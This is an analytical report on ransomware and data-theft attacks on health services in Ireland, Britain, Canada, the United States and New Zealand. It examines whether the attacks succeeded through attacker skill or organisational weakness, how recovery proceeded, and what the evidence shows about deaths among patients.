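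### Applying the three limits

The date of entry may have been partly skill-limited, but whether the attackers got in at all was organisation-limited. They failed with one employee four times before they succeeded, so a more convincing email might have let them in sooner. However, the same group had already infected other HSE workstations, the first in November 2020. Although investigators found no evidence that those infections contributed to the ransomware attack, the infections show that one alert employee would not have kept the group out.

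The missed alert on 31 March and those on 7 May were also organisation-limited. Nobody acted on them, so stealthier attackers would have gained nothing by avoiding them. PwC described the attackers' behaviour as "noisy" and thought modern monitoring would almost certainly have detected it.

Nobody knows why the attackers then did so little for five weeks. They may have been short of staff and busy with other victims. HHS counted at least 40 incidents worldwide in 2021 in which health organisations faced Conti, the ransomware used against the HSE, but several crews could use Conti, so the count is weak evidence of how busy this one was. The delay could also have occurred because one group sold or handed its access to another. The investigators attributed the original infection to one group and the later activity to another, which they had been tracking only since April 2021. This would fit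 a hand-off during the quiet weeks, but five weeks is a long time for one. The attackers may also have been waiting, or have been active without leaving a trace, since the HSE did not collect its logs in one place.

If the attackers paused because they were short of staff, labour limited the speed of the attack. The work from 7 May to the encryption took a week, so attackers who had started it on 31 March could have finished around 7 April. The HSE would then have suffered its losses five weeks earlier, and the attackers could have moved on to another victim that much sooner. The pause probably did not protect the HSE, which had not used the time to prepare, but it may have reduced the number of other victims.

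Within the HSE, the spread from 7 May depended mainly on the organisation's defences, as the attackers already had powerful accounts and faced few barriers. At Hospital A, their first method failed, so the spread also depended on their having a second one. The second method exploited a well-known flaw and did not require rare skill, but an attacker who could only reuse stolen passwords might have stopped there.

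The HSE's failure to respond on 12 and 13 May was organisational, since the antivirus software, the security supplier and Hospital A had all detected the attackers' activity. If the attackers had hidden themselves better, the failure would have been easier to excuse, but the result would have been the same.

These labels apply to whether and how the attack succeeded. Different attackers could still have done more harm, and a later section covers PwC's examples.

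### Was it easy?

PwC concluded that the HSE's weak security and frail IT systems let the attackers achieve their aims "with relative ease". This is well supported as a description of their methods, because they used familiar tools and some of their commands were basic and undisguised. HHS repeats PwC's findings on this point, but its briefing is based on PwC's review, so it isn't independent confirmation.

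The attackers may have been skilled even though their methods were simple, and the same HHS briefing calls the Conti operation "highly-sophisticated". PwC is not entirely consistent, since it also describes an attack of a "scale and complexity" that the HSE was not equipped to handle. Perhaps it meant that the attack was complex to respond to, even if it was simple to carry out.

PwC thought it likely that the HSE would have prevented widespread encryption if it had responded as Hospital A and the Department did. The HSE's response on the morning of 14 May supports this. Once staff understood what was happening, they decided to disconnect the whole network within two and a half hours of the first reports. They could presumably have done the same on 13 May.

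It is less clear whether they would have dared to disconnect the network. Doing so meant cancelling appointments and cutting doctors off from records during a pandemic, and on 13 May the case for it would have rested on antivirus alerts and one hospital's concerns. A less drastic response would have meant finding the attackers on an unknown number of servers and taking back dozens of administrator accounts in about a day. The attackers might have noticed and started the encryption early. PwC's "likely" seems reasonable if the HSE had begun a proper investigation on 7 May, when it had almost a week, but optimistic if it had responded only after Hospital A's message.

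Even on the more cautious reading, the success of the attack on the HSE depended more on the organisation's response than on the attackers' skill. The attackers already had what they needed, so greater skill would have gained them little, but the HSE would have had a good chance of stopping them if it had investigated its alerts.

The attackers' pace did matter a great deal at Hospital A and the Department of Health. Both had been compromised for two or three days when the ransomware ran, and the Department installed the software that protected it only near the end of that time. If the attackers had encrypted each organisation on the day they entered it, the Department would not have had that protection and Hospital A would not yet have reset its passwords. The attackers may have chosen to wait so that they could hit everyone at once. Both organisations responded well, but a faster attacker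 might not have given them enough time to do so.

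## How attackers got in and gained control in other cases

The attackers in Ireland needed an employee to open a malicious file. In five other attacks on health services and their suppliers between 2021 and 2025, the attackers logged in with someone else's username and password. Four of these were ransomware attacks. In the fifth, the attackers stole patients' documents through a weak web application and demanded money without encrypting anything.

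| Victim | First known entry | Way in | Main missing control | Time to encryption or theft | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland and Labrador's health system | 15 October 2021 | A user's remote login | Proper follow-up of alerts | 11 days to theft, 15 to encryption | Where the login came from |
| Advanced, an NHS supplier | 2 August 2022 | A customer's login | Multi-factor authentication | 29 hours to encryption | Where the login came from, and whether a server had a vital patch |
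| TransForm, which serves five Ontario hospitals | No date published | Administrator accounts | Multi-factor authentication | Unknown | Where the logins came from |
| Change Healthcare, United States | 12 February 2024 | A remote-access login | Multi-factor authentication | Nine days to encryption | How the attackers gained wider control |
| Manage My Health, New Zealand | About 21 December 2025 | A patient's login | A limit on whose documents a patient could open | Theft began almost at once | Who now holds the data |

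The evidence is uneven. Regulators used legal powers to investigate Advanced, TransForm and Manage My Health, while the public account of the Change Healthcare attack rests largely on the testimony of Andrew Witty, who ran its parent company at the time.

### Why a stolen password needs so little skill

If a remote-access page asks only for a username and password, anyone who enters the right ones gets the same access as the account's owner. A beginner with the right credentials is almost certain to get in, so extra skill adds almost nothing at this stage. Skill matters again with multi-factor authentication, because attackers must also obtain the owner's second proof of identity or trick the owner into approving the login, which some can do but many can't.

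Advanced supplies software to the NHS and other care providers. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined it £3.07 million over the 2022 attack. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives the times of the attack's main steps to the second. The attackers entered through a system called Staffplan. *Advanced Computer Software Group Limited* (2025), the ICO's short public summary, describes the account they used as a customer account. Staffplan had no multi-factor authentication. Two other applications, which together held about 95% of the personal data in Advanced's health division, did have it, but the attackers still reached the rest of the division's network from Staffplan.

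Advanced had built and tested a second login check for these older products more than a year before the attack. It held the check back partly because it planned to replace the products and partly because it thought customers would object. Some customers' staff were part-time cleaners or contract workers without a work device to receive a code. The ICO concluded that the check would probably have impeded the attackers at the login page and so prevented the theft and encryption that followed. That seems right for these attackers on this route, but it is less certain that closing one route would have kept them out permanently, because some of Advanced's earlier security tests had found other flaws that the attackers later exploited.

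At the other organisations, multi-factor authentication was missing for different reasons. Witty told Congress that UnitedHealth's policy required it on systems facing the internet, but that the Change Healthcare portal the attackers used did not have it. In Ontario, a technical limitation prevented multi-factor authentication on one of the three administrator accounts, which an outside vendor used. After the attack in Newfoundland, officials made it mandatory on the remote connections that still lacked it, according to IT World Canada's *Ransomware, compromised credentials were behind Newfoundland heathcare attack*. This suggests, but does not prove, that the attackers had used one of those connections.

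Attackers therefore got into Advanced and Change Healthcare because of limits in the organisations themselves, both of which could have had the missing control. The same is probably true of Newfoundland. It is also true of Ontario, although the realistic defence for the vendor's account was to restrict and monitor it. TransForm did this after the attack, when it began controlling the vendor's access manually.

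### Where the passwords came from

These conclusions cover only what happened at the login page. In the Newfoundland, Ontario and Advanced cases, investigators could not find out how the passwords had been obtained.

The Ontario investigators questioned the staff member and the vendor who held the accounts and had the staff member's computers examined, but found no phishing emails or other signs of theft. The hospitals' lawyer argued that the evidence had been lost on encrypted machines because the hospitals had refused to pay for the decryption key. Francisco Woo, the investigator in the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *PHIPA Decision 284* (2025), found this unconvincing. The attackers had the first account before they used it to get in, so evidence of its theft was unlikely to be on the systems they entered.

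Woo also thought the lack of multi-factor authentication had probably contributed to the theft of the logins. This point is weaker, because multi-factor authentication does little to stop someone stealing a password.

Nebraska's attorney general, who sued Change Healthcare in December 2024, alleged that the login used in that attack belonged to a low-level support employee and had appeared in a chat group that traded stolen passwords. Manage My Health is the only case where a reviewer gives a firm answer about how the login was stolen. CyberCX, a security company that reviewed the attack for New Zealand's health ministry, found that malware had captured a patient's login, according to 1News' *ManageMyHealth warned before massive data breach* (2026).

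The source of the password matters because the test also covers the work of whoever obtained it. Labour may limit how many passwords criminals can harvest in bulk. Writing a convincing message to one particular administrator takes more ability, so the number of attacks that start that way may depend on how many people can do it well. A hospital looks equally exposed at its login page in both cases, but better tools for attackers would affect the number of attacks differently. A reviewer who doesn't know the source can say that entry was organisation-limited, but not what limited the supply of passwords.

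### From one login to control of the network

In Ontario, the attackers seem to have had administrator rights from the start. They attacked TransForm, a non-profit that five hospitals in the south-west of the province set up to run their shared computer systems. They connected from outside with an administrator account that could reach the entire network. They used a second administrator account to take patient data from one of the hospitals, Bluewater Health, and a third to run a script that encrypted 192 virtual servers.

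TransForm's network was partly segmented. The attackers entered through a separate segment that held Bluewater Health's records system, but the first account they used had permission to cross into the rest of the network. Nearly all the hospitals' other core applications shared one segment. Internal barriers do little against an intruder whose account is allowed through them, so this stage was organisation-limited too. That judgement would change slightly if the attackers had found the second and third passwords after they got in, because finding them would have taken some work. Woo had no information suggesting that they did.

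Woo gives no date for the attackers' first entry, so the dwell time is unknown. Users began reporting slow systems late on 22 October 2023. Staff treated this as a minor fault for more than two hours, until remote logins began to fail. An administrator later found a ransom note. TransForm cut its internet connection 20 minutes later, about five hours after the first reports. The hospitals said that TransForm's containment measures stopped the attackers' script. If so, a faster script might have encrypted more servers before anyone understood the problem. Woo found the response time reasonable but recommended a review of how staff classify early alerts.

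At Advanced, the attackers logged in at 20:50 on Tuesday 2 August 2022 and had administrator rights over a whole domain about five and a half hours later. Forensic investigators thought the attackers had probably exploited a flaw in Microsoft software. The flaw had the highest possible severity score, and Microsoft had released a patch for it two years earlier.

Advanced could not say whether the affected server had the patch, because it kept no accurate patching records and its repairs after the attack overwrote the evidence. The ICO counted this against the company, which is reasonable when judging whether security was adequate, but it doesn't establish how the attackers gained control. It is far more likely that the patch was missing, in which case they used a well-known weakness and the stage was organisation-limited. Advanced patched its health systems haphazardly, and although it had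 bought a tool to scan for such flaws, it had never run the tool's vulnerability scans in that part of the business. If the server did have the patch, the attackers must have used another method, perhaps a much better one.

With administrator rights, the attackers switched off antivirus software, explored the network and copied about 19 gigabytes of data. The ransomware ran at 02:05 on Thursday, and Advanced found evidence of the intrusion only in the early hours of that day. A slower gang would also have succeeded, but even a company with good monitoring would have had just one working day to notice and remove these attackers.

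The attackers in Newfoundland took much longer. The published timeline lists no activity between their entry on 15 October 2021 and 25 October, when they gained administrator rights through a privileged account and began to spread through the network. They copied more than 200 gigabytes of data from 26 to 29 October and released the ransomware on the 30th. The ten-day gap is as hard to explain as the pause in Ireland. If it was due to a shortage of people, a better-staffed gang could have finished by about 20 October.

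Security tools raised alerts before the encryption, but staff did not investigate them properly. The province's privacy commissioner's office concluded that a proper investigation "may have prevented or reduced" the data theft, according to IT World Canada's *Newfoundland Health wasn't prepared for ransomware attack*. The cautious wording is justified because the published accounts do not give the dates of the alerts. Alerts on 25 October would have given the health service five days to prevent the encryption, but by the 29th most of the data had probably been stolen.

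The government and the commissioner's office described the attackers differently. In its report, the government said that Hive, the gang responsible, was known for "aggressive and sophisticated capabilities". The commissioner's office said that many of the techniques Hive used in this attack were basic and that the attack was "almost an inevitability" in the circumstances. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a capable gang can use simple methods. But the government shared the blame, so it also had an interest in making the attackers look formidable. Outsiders can't check either account because the commissioner's office left out the attackers' methods for security reasons.

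The commissioner's office had better evidence that the defences were weak. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner's *Report P-2023-001/PH-2023-002 Released* (2023) states that in 2020, more than a year before the attack, the health department received an assessment rating both the likelihood and the impact of a cyberattack as "high". In 2019, the consultancy Deloitte had listed security gaps at the agency about to take over the province's health IT. The commissioner stepped aside from the investigation after the government objected that he had once been an executive in the health department, and a delegate, Sean Murray, wrote the report.

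Much less is public about how the intruders gained control of Change Healthcare. Witty testified that after logging in they moved through the network in more sophisticated ways, copied data and released the ransomware on 21 February 2024. He gave no details that would let outsiders judge how sophisticated the intruders were, and a chief executive facing lawsuits has reason to emphasise their skill. Entry was organisation-limited, but what decided the later stages is unclear.

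### Theft without administrator rights

Manage My Health runs a New Zealand website and app where patients book appointments and read their health documents. It has about 1.85 million user accounts. A weakness in the application allowed someone logged in as one patient to open other patients' documents, so the attackers did not need to control a network. Over several days from about 21 December 2025, criminals calling themselves Kazu copied documents belonging to 99,416 people. They then demanded US$60,000.

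The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into the cybersecurity breach* (2026) lists optional multi-factor authentication among the company's failings. That failing probably mattered less here than in the ransomware cases. Among 1.85 million accounts, some will always have stolen passwords, so a hospital portal has to be safe even when an attacker has one patient's login. More importantly, the company lacked a reliable check that each patient could open only their own documents. CyberCX called the attack "neither technically sophisticated, nor particularly uncommon".

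The company had also received unusually specific warnings. An independent researcher raised concerns about its security in December 2022 and again in November 2025. The health ministry passed the November concerns to the company on the 17th, 34 days before the theft began. CyberCX judged the reported flaws similar enough to those the attackers used that they should have prompted rapid repairs, but it found no evidence of such repairs. The company's own earlier testing had also shown recurring problems with access control.

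The company's systems did not detect the theft. Health New Zealand, the national health service, saw the data offered for sale and told the company on the evening of 30 December. The company apparently fixed the weakness the next day. This is strong evidence that it could have defended itself, although it is easier to fix a weakness that attackers have just used than to find it from a general warning.

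The attackers reached one section of the platform, My Health Documents, where they could open thousands of strangers' documents. The reviewers found no evidence that they had taken anything from the other sections. More skill would have helped the attackers only if it had let them into the rest of the platform, so the theft's success depended more on the organisation's security than on their skill.

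The number of such thefts may instead be limited by attackers' labour. If similar weaknesses existed from 2022, as the researcher's first warning suggests, no known thief used them on this scale for three years, perhaps because few criminals had spent time looking. However, the company's detection was poor enough that it could have missed an earlier theft. Other portals had weaknesses too. Before CyberCX's review, a firm called Bastion examined several from the outside without trying to break in. Bastion found security vulnerabilities that the Ministry of Health then had to report to the portals' vendors, according to the ministry's *Public release of ‘Manage My Health’ cyber security breach review* (2026).

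It is still unclear who has the stolen documents. The criminals published a sample, which stayed online for several days. By May 2026, monitoring had found no sign that they had sold the rest. The ministry published a shorter version of CyberCX's report and withheld the full one, citing commercial confidentiality and the security of health information.

### One supplier, many hospitals

All five attacks hit an organisation that held data or ran systems for many others. In Newfoundland, one agency managed computer systems for four regional health authorities, and the attackers took personal information from three of them. Manage My Health served more than 680 health centres.

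At Advanced, the attackers stole data belonging to 16 British customers, but about 658 customers lost access to their software. The ransomware directly hit six products, and the company took three more offline as a precaution. Customers waited between 18 and 284 days to get their products back. Counting stolen records would leave out most of this damage. Oxford Health, an NHS trust that provides mental health and community care, lost its main patient record system because of the intrusion into Advanced's network.

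The attack on Change Healthcare had an even wider reach, because hospitals across the United States used the company to send bills to insurers. In an American Hospital Association survey the following month, 94% of hospitals reported financial effects. The government's breach register later recorded that the attack affected the data of about 190 million people.

The Manage My Health case shows how a hospital's records can end up in a supplier's system that the hospital barely understands. About 91% of the affected patients were in Northland, in the far north of New Zealand. Health New Zealand had begun sending discharge summaries from hospitals there to the company's portal so that patients could go home without waiting for printed copies. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2026) found no evidence that anyone considered the company's security when choosing it. The company was the obvious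 choice because about 70% of the region's general practices already used its portal. The project's steering group included senior managers and a company representative, but nobody with security or privacy expertise.

Health New Zealand also paid for practices in the region to use the portal, and many registered their patients. The company then filed hospital documents under any registered account, including accounts patients had never activated. Thousands of people had records that could be stolen from accounts they did not know about.

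Attacking suppliers saves attackers labour. A gang that can manage only a few intrusions a month can still disrupt hundreds of health organisations if one of its victims is a supplier like Advanced.

For hospitals, the "organisation" in "organisation-limited" has to include the supplier. An NHS trust that used Advanced's system would still have lost access to its records in August 2022, even if its own security was excellent. The trust could not have added a login check to Advanced's network, though it could have chosen a different supplier, demanded better security in the contract or prepared to work without the system.

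A detailed contract with a supplier does not guarantee basic security. Woo found that the five Ontario hospitals had an agreement with TransForm covering security safeguards and audits, and that their executives sat on its board, but the administrator accounts still had no multi-factor authentication. A small clinic that used the same supplier had a much weaker contract and suffered the same attack. In New Zealand, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner thought it unrealistic to expect every general practice to check a supplier's security, since most have no specialist to do it. No central body checked suppliers' security either. The Spinoff reported that a separate Deloitte review for Health New Zealand found security across the sector "inconsistent and insufficient", with too much reliance on outside companies.

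The New Zealand regulator recommended central checks on important suppliers and a law making them directly liable for their security. Britain already has such a law, which allowed the ICO to fine Advanced over data it handled only for its customers. The New Zealand regulator could act against Manage My Health because the company dealt directly with patients, but it might have had no power over a supplier that didn't. In September 2026 the regulator issued compliance notices to Manage My Health and Health New Zealand (Office of the Privacy Commissioner, 2026).

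Hospitals would not necessarily be safer running everything themselves. Many could not afford the staff, and the Newfoundland commissioner's office regarded the province's shared IT agency as a missed opportunity to bring all the regions up to one standard. Using several suppliers limits what a single failure can take down. The Ontario clinic lost its email but kept its patient records, which a different company hosted. But having more suppliers also gives attackers more companies to try, and someone has to check the security of each one.

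## Recovery time and harm to patients

Ransomware attackers can encrypt a health service's systems in one night, but the service may need months to recover. Much of that time is due mainly to factors other than what the attackers did. Patients seem to be at particular risk in the first days, before any recovery plan can restore much.

### What recovery involves

Technicians first need a clean copy of the data. Even if the attackers could not reach the backups, a recent backup may contain tools they planted before setting off the ransomware. An older backup is safer but lacks the latest test results and prescriptions. The choice is harder when the attackers were in the network for a long time before they were detected.

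The hospital also has to rebuild the system that checks logins. Attackers with administrator rights may have copied passwords or created accounts for later use, so the hospital cannot trust the old accounts. Most other systems rely on the login system, so it usually has to be restored early.

Somebody has to decide which systems to restore first. A laboratory system is of little use until it can receive patients' details and send results to the wards. Technicians need to know which computers support which kinds of care, and clinicians have to say which care is most urgent.

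The hardest decision is when to reconnect. Reconnecting too early could let the attackers back in or spread malware to other hospitals, but waiting keeps staff on paper, which is slow and causes its own errors. No test can prove that a network is free of intruders, so managers have to decide how much doubt to accept.

### Waikato's intact backups

On 18 May 2021, four days after the HSE's systems were encrypted, ransomware struck the Waikato District Health Board in New Zealand, which ran Waikato Hospital and several smaller hospitals. The Ministry of Health later commissioned a review from the security company InPhySec, which was published with heavy redactions as *Waikato District Health Board (WDHB) Incident Response Analysis* (2022).

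Waikato had avoided two common failures. Its patching was up to date, and software flaws played no part in the attack. A third party held its backups, which nobody could reach from the board's own network, so the attackers could not destroy them. InPhySec described several general security weaknesses but judged that only one, which is redacted in the published version, had directly affected the attack.

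The attack also went no further after the first day. Investigators found that the intruders had reached the corporate network but not the medical one. The board disconnected everything at once, including phones, printers and medical devices, and the ministry and a regional IT provider cut their own links to the board. InPhySec thought disconnecting everything was the right decision, although it took clinical systems offline that the attackers had not touched.

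The board could therefore begin restoring from backup almost immediately. Even so, several services were down for about two months, and the board did not formally close the incident until 10 November.

Part of the reason was poor preparation. The board had a response plan with clear roles, but staff had never rehearsed it, and it gave them too little help in deciding which systems to restore first. By 27 May technicians had recovered a substantial number of servers into quarantine, but the wards still did not have their services back. The IT team knew which applications ran on which servers, but not which applications each clinical service needed or how they depended on one another and on outside systems. The team worked in a different place from clinical staff and reportedly had little contact with their work.

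In the week ending 4 June, IT staff and a small group of clinicians drew up a plan to restore services in "waves", in order of clinical priority. The first five critical services in the second wave went live on 11 June, 24 days after the attack. The plan still had no dates for later services, because nobody knew how long each would take to restore.

Fear of the attackers also slowed reconnection. Experts had correctly identified the ransomware at the start, and it was a standard criminal product available to many gangs. InPhySec considered it unlikely to come with other kinds of attack or a lasting presence in the network. But people at the board described an "imagine the worst" mindset, encouraged by outside advisers, in which they prepared for a more persistent and capable attacker. They connected restored systems to the outside world only through a few narrow openings, an arrangement called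 the "hard shell".

The board had good reason to be cautious about reconnecting. Anyone could have rented the ransomware, and the attackers were still in touch with journalists, so they might have kept access to the network. InPhySec concluded that, in the first days, nobody could have been confident the attack was over. But it thought the board might have fully reconnected sooner if it had had a systematic assessment of how such criminals usually behave.

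The hard shell proved unworkable. Clinical staff needed more than 100 outside websites, and the IT team kept finding more. After nine days of using the restored applications in this limited state, the board found that connections it had thought peripheral were now critical, because manual work had worn staff out. On 22 June it set out a plan to reconnect its health network services together, largely as they had been before, and to review the security of each over the next six weeks. This decision was much easier than it would have been in May, because the board had found no remaining malicious software, had tightened its controls and had gone five weeks without another attack.

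### The HSE's decryption key

The HSE was in a worse position. The attackers had encrypted some of its online backups, and staff had copied backups to offline tape only periodically. The HSE was already restoring what it could when the attackers released their decryption key, six days after the encryption. Its incident responders confirmed the next day that the key worked, then built a more stable tool from it. PwC concluded that the HSE could recover all its data only because it had the key.

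| Time after the attack | Servers decrypted | Hospital applications restored | Community care applications restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 47% | 48% | 40% |
| Two months | 94% | 85% | 94% |
| Three months | 100% | 95% | 98% |

By 21 September the HSE had restored 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. The Comptroller and Auditor General puts the recovery at 130 days, compared with an average of 70. That average may cover data breaches in general, as the detection figure beside it does. If so, it is a poor benchmark for a national shutdown, because many data breaches leave systems running.

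Even with the decryption key, staff had to work out what to decrypt first. The HSE had no complete list of its applications in order of clinical priority, no register linking equipment to services, and no offline copies of essential documents such as network diagrams. Staff began with seven applications that the HSE had listed as critical under European security rules, and only later organised the work around whole clinical services. For some applications, they had to find out who owned them and even what they were for. A few employees held much of the knowledge about how the systems worked, so others had to wait for them.

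The HSE rebuilt its main login system within days, but email caused trouble for months. Staff sometimes found their mailboxes empty after the service returned, and by late September they had reported more than 38,000 email problems to the national service desk.

From 24 May each system had to pass security checks, called "go-to-green", before rejoining the network. Staff reconnected at least one possibly compromised system before the responders had cleared it, which shows why Waikato's managers worried about moving too fast.

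The HSE's central order to switch everything off and wait for instructions also left hospitals little room to use their own judgement. Hospital B hired an outside company to check its systems and could provide critical radiotherapy within the first week. According to PwC, the company confirmed that the ransomware had not affected the hospital. But PwC also lists Hospital B among those with encrypted files, so there was probably some damage there, but not much.

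### What depended on the attackers

The HSE was much larger than Waikato, so their recovery times are not directly comparable. But neither recovered quickly, even though both had the means to recover their data.

At Waikato, technicians had recovered many servers within nine days of the attack, but the plan to reconnect came only after 35 days. Much of the time in between went on working out what clinical staff needed and whether it was safe to provide it. Some of this work was unavoidable. This part of the delay was organisation-limited, because the board would have had the same gaps in its knowledge after an attack by a less skilled gang, and a more skilled gang would have gained little further advantage from them.

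The attackers controlled how much they encrypted. If they had reached Waikato's medical network, recovery would probably have taken longer, so the length of the whole outage may have depended partly on their skill.

The attackers also chose to release the HSE's decryption key, which mattered so much only because the HSE's backups were incomplete. With full, recent offline backups, the HSE could have managed without the key, though restoring so many servers would still have taken a lot of work.

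Doubt about whether the attackers had gone is harder to attribute to either the organisation's weakness or the attackers' skill. Waikato lost time guarding against attackers more dangerous than the ones it faced. Good logs and monitoring can reduce such doubt, so it is partly a weakness of the organisation. However, attackers who hide their tracks well could also prolong it, even if they had already left. Stealth could therefore slow recovery even at a hospital where it made no difference to the break-in.

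### Care without computers

On the morning of the HSE attack, 31 of Ireland's 54 acute hospitals announced they were cancelling at least some services. Emergency care continued. Staff wrote laboratory requests by hand and carried them to the laboratory, where colleagues typed them in. Some cancer patients could not safely continue radiotherapy without new scans, because their hospitals could not open the treatment plans. One surgeon telephoned a family doctor to locate a patient for an operation the patient had already had.

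The HSE's continuity plans did not cover a total loss of IT lasting weeks. Its four maternity hospitals with electronic records had planned for short outages, such as a system upgrade, and had to work for much longer without patients' histories. PwC thought the services best able to keep going were arguably those that still used paper records. Paper has its own everyday risks, so this does not justify keeping it, but hospitals going digital need to practise working without their systems.

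Neither review measured harm to patients. PwC found too little data to do so, partly because of a backlog of handwritten records and partly because the pandemic was disrupting care at the same time. InPhySec wrote that patient safety at Waikato was "largely assured", but this is weak evidence because effects on health services were outside the scope of its review. Hospitals are also reluctant to share what they know, according to Michigan Public (2023). The strongest evidence on deaths therefore comes from insurance records, which survive because they are kept outside the hospital's network.

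### Deaths among patients already in hospital

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) uses data from 2016 to 2021 to link ransomware attacks on American hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. An earlier version of the paper (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) counts 74 attacks affecting 163 hospitals.

The researchers focused on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, because the hospital could not have selected them in response to the attack. Comparing all patients before and during an attack would be misleading, since a hospital under attack turns some people away, and those it admits may be more or less ill than usual.

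These patients tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home, since serious illness means a longer stay. To allow for this, the researchers made the same comparison, around the same dates, at hospitals that were not under attack. The method is called difference-in-differences:

Effect = (death rate of patients still in hospital − death rate of patients already discharged, at attacked hospitals) − (the same difference at comparison hospitals)

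The researchers also adjusted for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other characteristics. In this calculation, they counted patients who died in the hospital before the attack as "already discharged."

Among Medicare patients who were in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital mortality rose by 1.27 percentage points compared with similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state, a 34% increase on a baseline of 3.74%. Compared with hospitals attacked later, it rose by 1.40 points, a 38% increase on a baseline of 3.64%. These figures, from the study's appendix, amount to roughly one extra death for every 70 to 80 of these patients.

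The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The standard error for the first estimate implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points. When Neprash and colleagues left out the two largest attacks, the estimates fell slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, and the first was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. In the earlier version, which used a broader group of comparison hospitals in the same state, the estimated rise was only 0.77 points, or 21%.

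The percentages also depend on the baseline. Even at the comparison hospitals, patients still in hospital on the attack date were two to three percentage points more likely to die there than patients whose stays had already ended, before any adjustment for illness. The increase is nearer 20% to 25% when measured against that higher risk, although the number of extra deaths is the same.

A more serious problem is that McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Many more patients die over that longer period, so a real effect may be harder to detect. But attacks may also have delayed discharges, so some people may have died in hospital who would otherwise have died soon afterwards at home or in a hospice. If so, the in-hospital figure overstates how many deaths the attacks caused.

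In the earlier version, the increase in mortality was larger, at 36% to 55%, in the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care. This supports the view that disruption was causing the deaths. The increase was also larger for Black patients, at 62% to 73%. The researchers connect this with other evidence that disadvantaged patients suffer most when hospitals are under strain.

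Hospitals hit by ransomware treated 17% to 24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to a study abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* found that first-week admissions fell by 14.7% at rural hospitals and 16.9% at urban ones.

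The disruption from WannaCry was milder. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found about 6% fewer admissions a day at infected hospitals during the week of the attack. It found no significant change in total activity across all English trusts, because averaging in the uninfected trusts obscured the effect on the infected ones.

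### Neighbouring hospitals

Some of the harm may fall on patients at other hospitals. McGlave and colleagues found that emergency visits across the hospital region stayed about the same during an attack, so nearby hospitals must have taken in nearly everyone the attacked hospital turned away. This also suggests that visits to attacked hospitals really did fall, rather than only appearing to because bills were missing.

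*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined 19,857 visits to two emergency departments before, during and after a month-long attack on a neighbouring health organisation. During the attack, the departments had more patients and ambulance arrivals, longer waits, and more people who left without seeing a doctor. The paper does not name the organisation, but Michigan Public used the date and location to identify it as Scripps, in San Diego.

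The most alarming figure is a fall from 40% to 4.5% in survival with good brain function among patients who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital and were taken by ambulance to hospitals near an attacked one. It comes from a study by Pham and colleagues, described in the systematic review *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*. Any one hospital sees few such cases, and one survivor among 22 patients would give a rate of 4.5%. The 40% rate is also unusually high for these patients, so chance may explain part of the fall.

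Neprash and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant rise in deaths among patients already admitted to neighbouring hospitals. Their estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 percentage points on a baseline of about 4%. The two findings are compatible because patients already in hospital have staff looking after them, while someone whose heart stops at home needs an ambulance, which may be queuing outside a crowded emergency department. The larger study also averages over many attacks, some of which caused little disruption.

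Investigating a single death can sometimes link it to a ransomware attack when statistics cannot. In June 2024 ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals in south-east London. King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust said a year later that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. Hospitals would have to investigate many more deaths to show how common such cases are.

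Most of the patients whom Neprash and colleagues studied would have gone home or died well before a recovery like Waikato's or Ireland's was complete. Restoring systems in one month instead of two would have been too late to help them, though it would have spared others weeks of cancelled appointments and delayed treatment. Patients in hospital on the first day depend more on whether staff can find their medication lists, order urgent tests and read scans while the computers are off, which a hospital can prepare for without knowing anything about the attacker.

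## Where the attackers' skill or intent set the limit

The reviewers in Ireland and New Zealand both listed ways in which the attack they examined could have done much more harm. Their assessments suggest that the harm depended on how capable and ruthless the attackers were, as well as on organisational weakness.

### Seven worse outcomes

PwC said the attack in Ireland could have been worse if the attackers had targeted medical devices, destroyed data at scale, used ransomware that spreads by itself, or encrypted cloud systems such as the one for COVID-19 vaccinations. InPhySec said the Waikato attack could have been worse if the attackers had infected the clinical network, stolen much more data, or compromised the backups. Neither firm estimated how likely any of these outcomes was. PwC attributed the decision not to target medical devices to the attackers' intent, and InPhySec explained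 why the backups survived. The reasons the other five outcomes didn't happen have to be inferred.

| Worse outcome | What probably prevented it | Not known |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland: medical devices targeted | Intent | How many devices the attackers could have reached |
| Ireland: data destroyed at scale | Intent | How much the HSE could have restored |
| Ireland: automatic spread | Choice of tools, perhaps skill | How many machines were open to it |
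| Ireland: cloud systems encrypted | Separation from the main network, or lack of interest | Whether the attackers tried |
| Waikato: clinical network infected | Perhaps the board's quick reaction | How the attackers moved |
| Waikato: larger data theft | Unclear | How much they took and why they stopped |
| Waikato: backups compromised | A working defence | Whether the attackers looked for them |

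The attackers' intent is a reasonable explanation for why nobody singled out Irish medical devices, but an attack can disable devices without targeting them. Although WannaCry wasn't aimed at the NHS, the National Audit Office reported that it infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment in England in 2017. Tampering with a device so that it mistreats a patient would presumably take specialist knowledge, but PwC didn't distinguish this from disabling a device.

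Destroying data at Ireland's HSE would have needed no more skill than encrypting it. A gang that wants a ransom has a good reason not to destroy data, since victims pay to get it back. Even so, the attackers could have caused much the same loss by withholding the decryption key.

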